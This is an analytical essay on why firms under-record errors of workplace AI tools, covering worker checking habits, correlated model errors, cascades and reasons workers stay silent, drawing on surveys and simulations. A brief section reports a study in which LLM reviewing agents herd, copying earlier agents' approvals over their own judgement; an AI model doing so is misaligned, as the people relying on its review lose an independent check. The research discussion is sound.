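Few workers say they are required to use AI, but many are expected to. In Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,078 US workers, 89% had used AI for work but only 6% said they were required to. Howdy.com found that 51% of its respondents were officially expected to use AI and another 24% unofficially. These results are compatible because an expectation is weaker than a requirement and Howdy.com surveyed only people who already used AI.

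Many of those people seem to like using AI. In Howdy.com's survey, 92% agreed with their leaders' approach to AI, and 56% paid for more powerful tools themselves, spending an average of $68 a month. Pressure to produce more could also lead people to pay for a better tool, but it is hard to believe that most of them secretly wanted to stop using AI.

Workers also refuse AI for particular tasks. The University of Georgia's *Using AI at work* describes a Henley Business School survey of 2,900 full-time workers, 63% of whom sometimes chose not to use AI tools available to them. This counts against any claim that pressure leaves people no way to act on their doubts. Most can stop using the tool for the work it does badly and keep using it for the rest.

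In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), 26% of workers said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. Even if we could identify all these workers, we wouldn't know how many had caught AI in an error, because workers who limited their use of AI cited pride (39%) more often than distrust of its accuracy (33%).

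## Errors that go unnoticed because people stop checking

Imitation and adoption pressure can suppress evidence of an error only if somebody has noticed it. If workers pass on AI output without reading it closely, most of its errors never become private signals. A firm could then have an almost empty error log even if its staff were completely candid and did not copy each other. Premise 1, that workers notice some errors, therefore depends on how much they check.

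Workers can have sensible reasons not to check. In Tenev's model, vetting a tool stops being worthwhile once too many colleagues use it for the firm to punish failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* shows mathematically that rational workers may also check less because they bear the effort of checking, while their employer judges them only on results. In that paper's model, a tiny difference in two workers' ability to verify can lead one to check carefully and the other to delegate the work to the AI.

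### A simulation of users who stop checking

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated what happens when such users can also see one another. In each round, every user gets a task and either solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies the answer. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one ½ and a wrong one 0. Users estimate the value of each option from their beliefs about the AI:

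- **Solve alone:** U_S = p − c_solve
- **Accept:** U_A = P(correct) + ½P(partly correct) − c_AI
- **Verify:** U_V = P(correct) + ½(1 + m)P(partly correct) + e·p·P(wrong) − c_AI − c_check

*p* is the user's chance of getting the task right without AI, *m* is the share of a partly correct answer's shortfall that checking repairs, and *e* is the chance that checking exposes a wrong answer. When it does, the user falls back on their own work. The *c* terms are the costs of solving, using the AI and checking. Users usually pick the option with the highest value but sometimes pick another.

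Users learn whether an answer is correct only by checking it. Accepting an answer unchecked also affects their beliefs about the AI, but this evidence is weaker and too favourable, because some bad answers look better than they are.

Biswas then let users learn from their peers' experiences. This brought their levels of trust closer together, but overreliance (the average score lost by accepting answers unchecked) stayed at 0.30 to 0.31, whether or not a few users had far more connections than the rest. Everyone faced the same AI and similar tasks, so their peers' experiences were on average no better or worse than their own. Peers could shift overreliance if they passed on their beliefs instead. It fell from 0.299 to 0.272 when the best-connected users started out sceptical.

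Social proof had a much larger effect. Biswas modeled it as a bonus added to the value of accepting an answer, equal to *s* times the share of a user's peers who had just accepted one without checking it. As *s* rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks on which users verified the AI's answer fell from 0.29 to 0.002, and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

In an invented example, a user thinks the AI's answer has a 50% chance of being correct, 20% of being partly correct and 30% of being wrong. If *p* = 0.6, *m* = *e* = 0.5, c_solve = c_check = 0.1 and c_AI = 0, verifying is worth 0.64, accepting 0.60 and solving alone 0.50. Under Biswas's rule for turning values into choices, the user verifies 52% of the time. If *s* is 0.3 and the user's opinion of the AI stays the same, that falls to 24% when half of the user's peers accept answers unchecked and to 7% when all of them do.

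This is therefore a way for herding to lower the notice rate, not an information cascade, and it would leave the firm with little evidence for anyone to withhold.

Biswas did not fit the model to data, so the figures 0.29 and 0.002 do not describe any actual workplace. The model also assumes that people find unchecked use more attractive when they see others doing it. The simulation shows how far verification could fall if that assumption is true, but testing the assumption would require studying people.

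### Three remedies

Biswas compared three remedies for a population with a poor AI, hard tasks and *s* = 0.3. Regret in this table is the value users lose by not choosing the best available option.

| | Share of tasks verified | Overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Users also see when peers verify | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Social proof weakened by 40% | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
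| Cost of checking cut by three-quarters | 0.12 | – | 0.24 |

Making verification visible works best because people who see others checking start to do the same. Making checking easier helps least, which Biswas attributes to the remaining social pressure to use AI without checking.

The ranking also reflects how strong Biswas made each remedy. Visible verification could add up to 1.0 to the value of checking, as much as a correct answer is worth, while social proof added at most 0.3 to the value of unchecked use. Weaker versions of visible verification brought only a partial recovery. Making checking easier reduced users' effort by about 0.11 on a typical hard task, and weakening social proof reduced the appeal of unchecked use by at most 0.12. These two remedies were about equally strong and had fairly similar effects on verification.

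Easier checking also looks better for collecting evidence of errors. It tripled the share of tasks users verified, from 4% to 12%, which would roughly triple the number of errors they could notice. Regret probably rose because easier checking made the best option more valuable, so users who still didn't check missed out on more.

### What reviewers miss when they do check

Checking an answer doesn't guarantee finding its errors. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. The researchers, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, randomly told managers one of three things about who had drafted the documents:

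- the manager, using an AI tool
- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the manager
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager

The documents were the same in each case. Among the 813 managers analyzed, the supposed author made no significant difference on average to any of the main outcomes.

The label did matter to managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, who made up 23% of the 1,261 managers in an initial survey. Their accuracy score, which combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct, was 16% lower when they thought an AI employee had written the documents than when they thought they had used an AI tool. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that 18% fewer errors were caught, without limiting the figure to these managers. The 18% seems to come from this group,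 because the paper's regression estimates imply that they caught about 39% of the errors with the tool label and 32% with the AI-employee label.

Companies chose whether to put AI on their charts, so these managers may differ from others in some way that explains the result. Wiles and colleagues checked whether AI use, industry or company size produced the same pattern, and none did.

When an AI employee was the supposed author, the same managers assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and the AI about 8 points more. The share who asked for a second reviewer also rose from 50% to 72%, even though an unnecessary request would cost them money. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," Wiles says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. But a second reviewer might catch some of the errors the managers missed,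 so the firm could lose less evidence than the drop in the managers' accuracy suggests.

For premise 1, the label matters less than how many errors managers missed regardless of it. At companies without AI on their charts, managers who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work caught only 42% of the errors, even though they knew they were supposed to review the documents. About 29% of the passages they flagged contained no planted error, so a firm that collected such reports would also have to sort out many false alarms.

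### How often workers check

To estimate a notice rate, we would need to know what share of AI outputs people check, which the three surveys here don't measure. Telangana Today describes a global study in which 66% of workers relied on AI at work without verifying its output. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of workers put human judgment first. Of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking, three-quarters said they checked at least sometimes. These results may not conflict, because someone who checks contracts but not routine emails could belong to all three groups.

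People may also overestimate how carefully they check. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, 66% of managers with AI on their company's organizational chart agreed that they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers. Yet it was this group that caught fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had written the documents.

A UK survey by the company UnlikelyAI, reported by Onrec, suggests that workers spend a lot of time checking AI output. Respondents estimated that employees in their organisation spent 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and another 2 hours 30 minutes verifying, checking or redoing its output. These are guesses about other people's time, and the second figure combines looking for errors with fixing them.

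Work records are better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. We would expect the opposite if people had generally stopped checking.

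Programming may be a special case, though. Many software teams require a colleague to review each change, and others can see the reviewer's comments. Reviewers therefore record the errors they notice, and their colleagues learn that checking is normal, much as in Biswas's most effective remedy. An employee who drafts a message with AI usually has no such reviewer.

Checking is also unpleasant work. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when something they are creating is finished. Someone checking an AI draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so it is hard to know when to stop. In the UnlikelyAI survey, 51% found validating AI output frustrating.

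This burden gives people a reason to check less even if they never see a colleague use AI. None of these studies varied what people knew about their colleagues' checking, so we can't learn from them how much herding adds. Biswas suggests estimating this with an experiment that varies whether workers see their peers verify AI output or use it unchecked, and measures how often the workers then verify it themselves.

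### Misjudging how much the tool helps

People can also fail to notice that a tool is slowing them down. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. On average, the developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

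The slowdown found in METR's first trial may no longer hold. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new recruits (METR, 2026). Both estimates were uncertain enough that a slowdown remains possible.

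The true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR therefore considers the new figures unreliable and thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

Tools have improved since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. That pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether users judge their gains more accurately than they did in 2025.

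METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains.

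The same misjudgement occurs outside programming. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to predict how long short tasks would take with and without GPT-4o, now an old model, and had another 836 people do them. The tasks included naming ten Olympic medallists and summarising an article. People predicted unaided times accurately, but the tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than predicted. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a similar result, in which the predicted time with AI was 43 seconds and the actual time was 86.

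Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake ease for speed. Those who used AI found the tasks less tiring, even though the tasks took about as long overall. Frequent AI users misjudged the time savings about as much as infrequent users did, so experience alone may not correct the mistake.

Perceptions of AI's benefits can still change. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes surveys by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Developers may have become more realistic about the savings, or they may have been spending the saved time correcting AI output.

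A worker who wrongly believes that a tool saves time can pass this belief on in good faith, and asking more workers would not correct it if most of them make the same mistake. But misjudging time is different from missing a policy that the tool made up. Someone who enjoys a tool and overrates its speed might still catch most of its errors.

### How much unchecked use could explain

The firm whose AI tool makes 1,000 errors a week gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose its workers catch 42% of the errors in outputs they check, as the managers reviewing an AI tool's work did, and none in the outputs they don't check. As before, they report 2% of the errors they notice.

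| Share of outputs checked | Errors noticed | Errors recorded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 420 | 8 |
| Half | 210 | 4 |
| A quarter | 105 | 2 |
| A tenth | 42 | 1 |

If workers check a quarter of the outputs, 750 of 1,000 errors are in work that nobody checks. Workers miss another 145 when they check, they notice 103 but don't report them, and two reach the record. Nearly 90% of the errors are therefore missing from the record because nobody noticed them, rather than because workers stayed silent.

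However, a lack of checking alone is unlikely to leave the record of errors almost empty. If workers reported everything they noticed, even the firm that checked a tenth of its outputs would record 42 errors a week, enough to show that the tool has problems. The count would fall to eight a week only if workers checked less than 2% of outputs. Checking falls that low in Biswas's simulation, but nothing in the surveys or code review records suggests that it has in real workplaces.

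The 42% figure is only a guide. Real workers may know their own subject better than the managers knew these documents, and some errors are obvious without a deliberate check. But the managers knew they were supposed to review the documents, while a worker in a hurry might only skim.

A random audit of finished work could still find errors that nobody noticed, but not the invented policy, because the employee removed it before sending her message. To find corrected errors, the firm would have to compare AI drafts with the versions employees sent, or have employees report their corrections.

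## Shared models and evidence that is not independent

When a hundred people in a firm say that they are happy with an AI tool, their reports can provide little more evidence about its quality than one person's would, because they may all have received the same wrong answer. Suppose they all asked it about parental leave, and it told each of them that the policy allows 14 weeks when the real figure is 12. The answer looks reasonable, so nobody checks it, and all hundred remain satisfied with the tool.

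Even when users encounter correlated errors because they share a model, an additional user can still reveal new faults. A lawyer and an accountant who use the same model for different work will run into different faults. But users can share a blind spot, which is an error that the model makes for all of them and that none of them recognizes because it looks right.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If *k* people judge the tool, and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes, their verdicts are worth this many independent ones:

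independent verdicts = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred users are worth about nine independent ones, and a thousand are worth fewer than ten. (The 0.1 is invented.)

### Counting the same evidence twice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested how often people treat repeated evidence as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate of an unknown number. Subjects saw the first computer's estimate and reports from three intermediaries. Each intermediary had averaged the first estimate with one of the other three. If the first estimate is 100 and the others are 60, the subject sees 100, 80, 80 and 80. Those numbers average 85, but the four original estimates average 70.

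The median subject went 68% of the way from the correct answer to the double-counted one. When the intermediaries passed on separate estimates, the figure was 5%. Enke and Zimmermann found that tripling the stakes made almost no difference, and that subjects did not improve over ten rounds. But in a simpler version of the task, the median subject stopped double-counting.

Other evidence suggests that people can handle repetition when it is easy to see. In one part of *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, the study by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker mentioned earlier, people moved one at a time and only had to add their own signal to the previous person's total. Three-quarters of them did so correctly. Repetition is harder to see in offices, because workers often don't know which colleagues used AI for a piece of work, or which model they used.

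One person with one tool can make the same mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when the two overlap, and so counts the shared part twice. An employee who learned the leave policy from an outdated web page might feel reassured when an AI trained on that page gives the same answer.

### Wang's model of a shared AI

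*AI in Information Cascades* (Yiqun Wang, 2026) adds a shared AI to the standard cascade model. Financial analysts arrive one at a time and recommend buying a stock or not. Each analyst has probability λ of being an AI user, who gets the AI's verdict instead of doing her own research. The verdict is the same for every AI user and is right with probability q_A. The other analysts do their own research, which is independent of everyone else's and right with probability q_I. Later analysts see what each earlier analyst recommended but not how she reached it. All the analysts reason correctly, so none of them treats correlated evidence as independent (correlation neglect).

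Suppose independent research is right 70% of the time and the AI is right less often. Analysts who use the AI then start following earlier recommendations sooner than the others, because they have less reason to trust their own signal. Once they do, their choices no longer depend on the AI's verdict, so nobody else learns what it was.

A weak AI affects the risk of a wrong cascade in two opposing ways. When several analysts repeat its verdict, runs of identical recommendations become more common, and such a run can start a wrong cascade. But analysts know that a run may only reflect the AI's verdict, so they discount it and rely on their own research for longer. If they settle ties by tossing a coin, as in the office model, wrong cascades are less likely than they would be without AI when a small share of analysts use it, and more likely when more than half do. If they settle ties by following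 their own research, any amount of AI use makes wrong cascades more likely.

The AI counts as strong when its accuracy exceeds

q_I² / (q_I² + (1 − q_I)²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

which is also how confident a person should be after two independent signals agree. Take an AI that is right 90% of the time, and suppose that the first analyst recommends buying.

1. Analysts who do their own research copy her. She may have used the AI, so her recommendation is slightly better evidence than their own.
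2. The run continues until an AI user arrives whose AI advises against buying. She knows that the first analyst can't have used the AI and that the other independent analysts merely copied. She therefore trusts the AI and breaks the run.
3. Her dissent reveals the AI's verdict, which is strong enough for everyone to follow from then on. If no dissenter ever appears, people gradually conclude that the AI agrees with the run.

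The analysts end up following the AI and are wrong 10% of the time, as often as the AI is. The share of AI users affects only how quickly this happens, and the quality of the independent research makes no difference.

When the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%, its verdict is still revealed, but independent research can overrule it. The more accurate the AI is, the more contrary recommendations are needed to overrule it. Because that number rises in whole steps, the chance of a wrong cascade can suddenly jump. In Wang's example, 10% of analysts use the AI, and one of the jumps comes at 84.5%. The analysts settle on the wrong answer about 11.7% of the time when the AI is just below that accuracy and 15.5% of the time when it is just above. Their error rate doesn't return to 11.7% until the AI's accuracy reaches about 88.3%. As with the published evaluation in the office model, the better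 source does more harm because people stop contributing independent evidence that would have corrected some of its mistakes.

Wang's model is about decisions people make with AI, so applying it to judgements about AI requires further assumptions. It fits best when managers ask the same chatbot which AI tool to buy. To apply it to workers who judge a tool from experience, we would have to treat their shared impression of the tool's output as the common signal. We would also have to assume that some workers have only that impression while others check the output against an independent source, that each worker decides once, and that nobody knows which colleagues have checked.

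Even then, the model assumes that the AI's verdict is equally reliable whether the stock is good or bad, which fits workplace AI tools badly. A bad tool that makes plausible errors leaves much the same impression as a good one, so the shared impression is most likely to mislead when the tool is bad.

### How people weigh a shared AI

Real people follow a shared AI less consistently than these analysts do. Lu and colleagues analysed data from an earlier experiment in which 538 people judged whether news stories were true. In each of 480 groups, 11 people judged the same story in turn and saw any earlier verdicts. A third of the groups had no AI. In the rest, everyone also saw the same AI verdict, either before or after forming a first impression. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

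If people had known these figures, they should always have followed the AI, but the first person in a group agreed with it only about 65% of the time. All 11 members agreed with it in only 4% of the groups that saw it first and 12% of those that saw it later. The AI's mistakes still misled people. When it was wrong, the majority reached the right answer in 33% to 38% of groups, compared with about 54% of groups without AI.

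People who saw the AI's judgement after forming an impression gave it about half as much weight as that impression, and as much as the judgements of three or four other people. When they saw it first, they gave it as much weight as the judgements of about six other people. This suggests that a firm that wants independent opinions of an AI answer should ask people for their views before showing them the answer.

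The averages do not show that a minority were prone to cascade. About 20% of people gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, so the AI alone could start a cascade among them. Another 46% trusted their own impression much more than the AI, and the rest did not clearly fit either description. If everyone in a group follows an AI that is right 85% of the time, their agreement justifies odds of only 5.7 to 1 that the AI is right, however large the group is.

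These weights come from one experiment in which people had little evidence beyond a hunch. An employee who has checked an AI answer against the policy has much better evidence and would probably give the AI less weight.

### Whether different models would help

One remedy is for people to use different models. Lu and colleagues simulated a crowd in which some people trusted the AI too little and others too much. Replacing one shared AI that was right 85% of the time with a separate AI for each user raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99%. The simulation assumed that the AIs made independent errors, which is not true of real AIs.

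*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. People who use better models see fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they see are more likely to be the same, even if they use different models.

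Taking a majority vote among models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

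Workers who check one model's answer with another face the same problem on a smaller scale. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define *false agreement* as two models accepting the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families when they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. At those correlations, both models would accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims. In their tests, using different families reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims.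 With another way of reading the verdicts, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate second model may matter more than choosing one from another company, and looking up the policy would avoid the problem.

They also describe a check that needs no answer key. A user asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' text answers. It can't expose the rest, where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

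Errors shared among models don't necessarily spread to people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Yet forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus did not detectably shift towards the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch. This is weak evidence about offices because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, its later forecasts began barely two months after the launch, and Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models.

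### Agents that review one another

Some firms now have AI agents review work by other agents, which introduces herding among the reviewers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* adapted the music-download experiment for 13 models, whose agents read song lyrics and recommended the songs they liked. When agents could see earlier recommendations, most models departed further from their independent choices than people had in the original experiment. Human groups moved back towards their independent preferences in 15 of 16 worlds, but the agents did not reliably do so.

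More capable models herded less, and newer models than those tested may herd even less. The agents were also recommending songs, which is a matter of taste, and had no incentive to be right. Even so, it would be sensible to hide earlier approvals from an agent that reviews code or a report, so that it at least can't copy them.

### Errors that others can reproduce

Correlated errors are easier to confirm than isolated ones once someone reports them. If the tool gives everyone the wrong leave policy, a sceptical colleague can ask it the same question and see for herself. If the error appears in 80% of attempts and three colleagues each try once, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will see it. If it appeared in 5% of attempts, the chance would be 14%, and if none of them saw it, they might blame the person who reported it.

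Some errors may even reappear in other companies' tools. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. However, a fault can be harder to reproduce after an update or when the prompt includes confidential documents.

Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth*, modelled people who feel pulled towards the consensus but can pay to investigate a claim and get proof that anyone can check. Under some conditions, investigating gives the group a chance of escaping a wrong cascade, but people can also conceal the proof they find.

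The first report is much more valuable if colleagues can reproduce the error, because the firm then needs only one. In the earlier example, one fault caused 50 errors a week, and workers noticed 20 of them and reported 2% of those. If they reported independently, the firm would have an 87% chance of receiving at least one report within five weeks. If the error looked so plausible that workers noticed only one case a week, that chance would fall to about 10%, and the firm would wait almost a year on average for the first report.

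## Errors that workers notice but do not report

Even when an error is easy to reproduce, someone has to report it first. According to premise 4, neither what workers do nor what they tell others reveals the errors they notice. A worker could have at least four reasons for keeping an error to herself, and her colleagues' heavy use of the tool would affect each one differently.

| Reason for silence | What colleagues' use of the tool might do to it |
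|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Strengthen it, if criticising a popular tool feels risky |
| Fear of revealing that she used AI | Weaken it, because open use by others leaves her less to hide |
| Belief that reporting is pointless | Strengthen it, if she assumes someone else has already reported the error |
| Ease of fixing the error and moving on | Nothing |

A herd could therefore make some workers quieter and others more open, so its overall effect on the report rate could go either way.

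### Fear of retaliation

The most alarming figures come from WRITER (2026), which sells AI agents to large businesses. Around the start of 2026, it surveyed 1,200 employees who used generative AI at work and 1,200 executives, across the United States and several European countries. According to HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of the employees had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten employees felt unsafe raising such problems at their company, for fear of retaliation. Yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

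These figures don't show how many errors workers noticed but did not report. The three in ten who were afraid are a share of all employees, most of whom had seen no such output, so that group could include all of the employees who had seen it or none of them.

People who are uneasy about reporting sometimes do it anyway. Innovative Human Capital describes a 2025 Case IQ survey about misconduct of any kind, in which 81% of employees had witnessed misconduct and 72.7% of those witnesses had reported it. This means 59% of all employees had reported misconduct, but only 50.9% said they were comfortable making reports. At least 8% of employees had therefore reported misconduct and were not comfortable doing so, though reporting it may be what made them uncomfortable.

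Workers also fear reporting problems that have nothing to do with AI. Fair Play Talks describes a survey of more than 1,000 Americans by the law firm Outten & Golden, in which one in three said that fear of retaliation or other consequences would stop them from reporting unethical or illegal conduct. WRITER's figure is about the same, so it may mostly reflect how people feel about reporting anything to an employer.

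The executives may be less mistaken than they seem. If 70% of the staff at every firm felt safe, an executive who said that employees were generally comfortable would be right about most of them. But that belief gives the executive little reason to look for the errors that the other 30% have seen.

Adoption pressure could make workers more afraid to report problems. According to HRreview, WRITER's report warned that workers might stay quiet to avoid seeming resistant to innovation. In the same survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use AI, and a worker could reasonably worry that complaining about the tool would put her in that group. However, the figures don't show whether employees at those firms were any more afraid to report. The figures on fear also concern harmful or unethical output, and far fewer people would expect retaliation for mentioning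 that a draft contained the wrong date.

### Hiding AI use hides its errors

To report an AI error, a worker usually has to admit that she used AI. An experiment that Atlassian ran in spring 2026 suggests why she might not want to. Atlassian asked 961 full-time US knowledge workers to rate a hypothetical colleague who had written an email summarising a business proposal. Everyone read the same email, but some also saw a short note saying that the colleague had used AI.

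Participants who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project. Atlassian also says they rated the colleague as ten times lazier, but that ratio is hard to interpret because it would be large if hardly anyone thought the other colleague lazy. The colleague's stated motive made some difference, with 43% recommending the colleague when the note said that AI had saved time and 51% when it said that AI had helped to support the team and client. Both percentages were clearly lower than for the colleague who never mentioned AI.

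The penalty depended on the workplace. Participants whose teams celebrated AI use perceived almost no difference in laziness and rated the AI user as more efficient. Atlassian did not assign people to workplaces at random, so this may partly reflect who works there. But if the culture itself is responsible, widespread and open use of AI makes its errors easier to disclose, which is the opposite of what the herding argument predicts.

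Stigma against AI can therefore suppress evidence of its errors, just as pressure to use it can. A worker may face both if her director wants more AI use and her teammates look down on it. She might then tell the director that she uses AI all the time, avoid mentioning it to her teammates, and not report its errors to any of them.

Disclosure is even harder for workers who use a banned tool. HRreview reports that 16% of employees in WRITER's survey used AI systems their employer had explicitly prohibited. These employees can't report a figure the AI invented without admitting they broke policy, so an employer that bans a tool may learn less about its faults than one that allows it.

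Workers also hide AI use for reasons other than shame and fear. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers in the winter of 2024–25 for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* and found that some regarded removing the signs of AI as a professional skill. A lecturer avoided words such as "delves" that he had learned to look for in students' work. A social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet and let her think he was a genius so that people would keep coming to him for help. A cybersecurity engineer believed that everyone used AI but wouldn't admit to using it herself while her employer's policy was still in draft.

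When workers edit out the signs of AI, they also remove its errors, and careful editors remove more of both. Xia and colleagues warn that such habits can create "organisational silences" that make it harder for a firm to detect errors. They did not measure how many errors their participants noticed or reported, so their warning is an inference from how participants talked about their work.

The same interviews suggest that some workers might enjoy reporting errors. One woman who writes bids for contracts teased colleagues when she recognised AI text in their work, and used the examples to argue that AI couldn't replace the team. Catching the AI in a mistake showed that she knew her job. Atlassian's participants rated someone who had used AI to write a good email, and they might have been kinder to someone who said she had caught the AI inventing a policy. If so, workers would face a smaller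 penalty for disclosing an AI error than for disclosing AI use, even though disclosing an error reveals more.

Hiding AI use may be less common than it was. In an Atlassian survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers, nearly 80% said they were open about their use with managers and peers. Xia and colleagues cite an older survey in which 53% of employees did not disclose their use to their employers. But they also cite research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's, so some of those who say they are open may not be.

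### Asking a colleague less often

Some errors come to light without anyone deciding to report them. If the employee with the invented policy had asked a colleague whether it existed, the colleague would have learned about the mistake too. AI may be making such conversations rarer.

In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 US knowledge workers short scenarios in which they did a task with or without AI on a day when a presentation was due. Each task was finding information, brainstorming, or getting feedback or reassurance about a piece of work. After each scenario, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

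AI use lowered the average rating by 0.24 points. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41. It was 0.26 for feedback on a piece of work, where a colleague would have the best chance of spotting an AI error. The drops for the other two tasks were too small to distinguish from chance. The drop did not clearly depend on whether the AI assisted with the task or did all of it.

Whether colleagues could see the exchange with the AI mattered much more. Using AI privately lowered the rating by an estimated 0.39 points compared with not using it, while using it in a shared workspace lowered it by only about 0.09. One participant felt more able to ask for help in a shared workspace because colleagues "already know that I'm using AI". If colleagues read the exchange, they could also see the AI's errors, and Premise 2, that colleagues can see use but not errors, would no longer hold.

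These findings cover only what people said they would do, and the drops are modest. Chow and colleagues also screened out anyone who distrusted AI's reliability, so their results provide little evidence about workers who have just seen it make an error. Those workers may well turn to a colleague. ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* describes a 2025 survey in which 75% of developers said they would ask a co-worker when they did not trust an AI's answer.

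### Not worth reporting

Fear and concealment can explain only part of a very low report rate. In the earlier example, workers noticed 400 errors a week and left 392 of them unreported. Suppose that 30% of the workers are afraid to report errors, as in WRITER's survey, another 25% hide their AI use, and none of these people report anything. If everyone notices errors equally often, these two groups account for 220 of the 392 unreported errors. The other 172 would have been noticed by workers who are neither afraid to report errors nor hiding their AI use.

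Some workers may think that reporting an error would achieve nothing. HR Insights Today puts the share of employees who don't report misconduct for this reason at 56%. That figure isn't about AI, but the belief may be even more reasonable for AI errors. Most employers can't fix the model they rent, and since nearly everyone knows that AI makes mistakes, another one may not seem worth reporting.

Fixing an error is often easier than explaining it. One person Xia and colleagues interviewed builds software with AI and said that when the AI gets confused, "I'll jump in and I'll fix it." A software engineer described his workplace's attitude as "Just get the job done." Neither needed a colleague's example or a boss's threats to leave errors unreported.

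A hypothetical example shows why the firm loses time when workers fix faults without reporting them. Suppose a recurring fault takes a worker one minute to fix and five minutes to report, and she meets it once a month. If her report leads to a repair, she needs five months to recover the time she spent on it, and the tool may have changed by then anyway. But if 50 people across the firm meet the fault every week, the repair saves at least 50 minutes a week.

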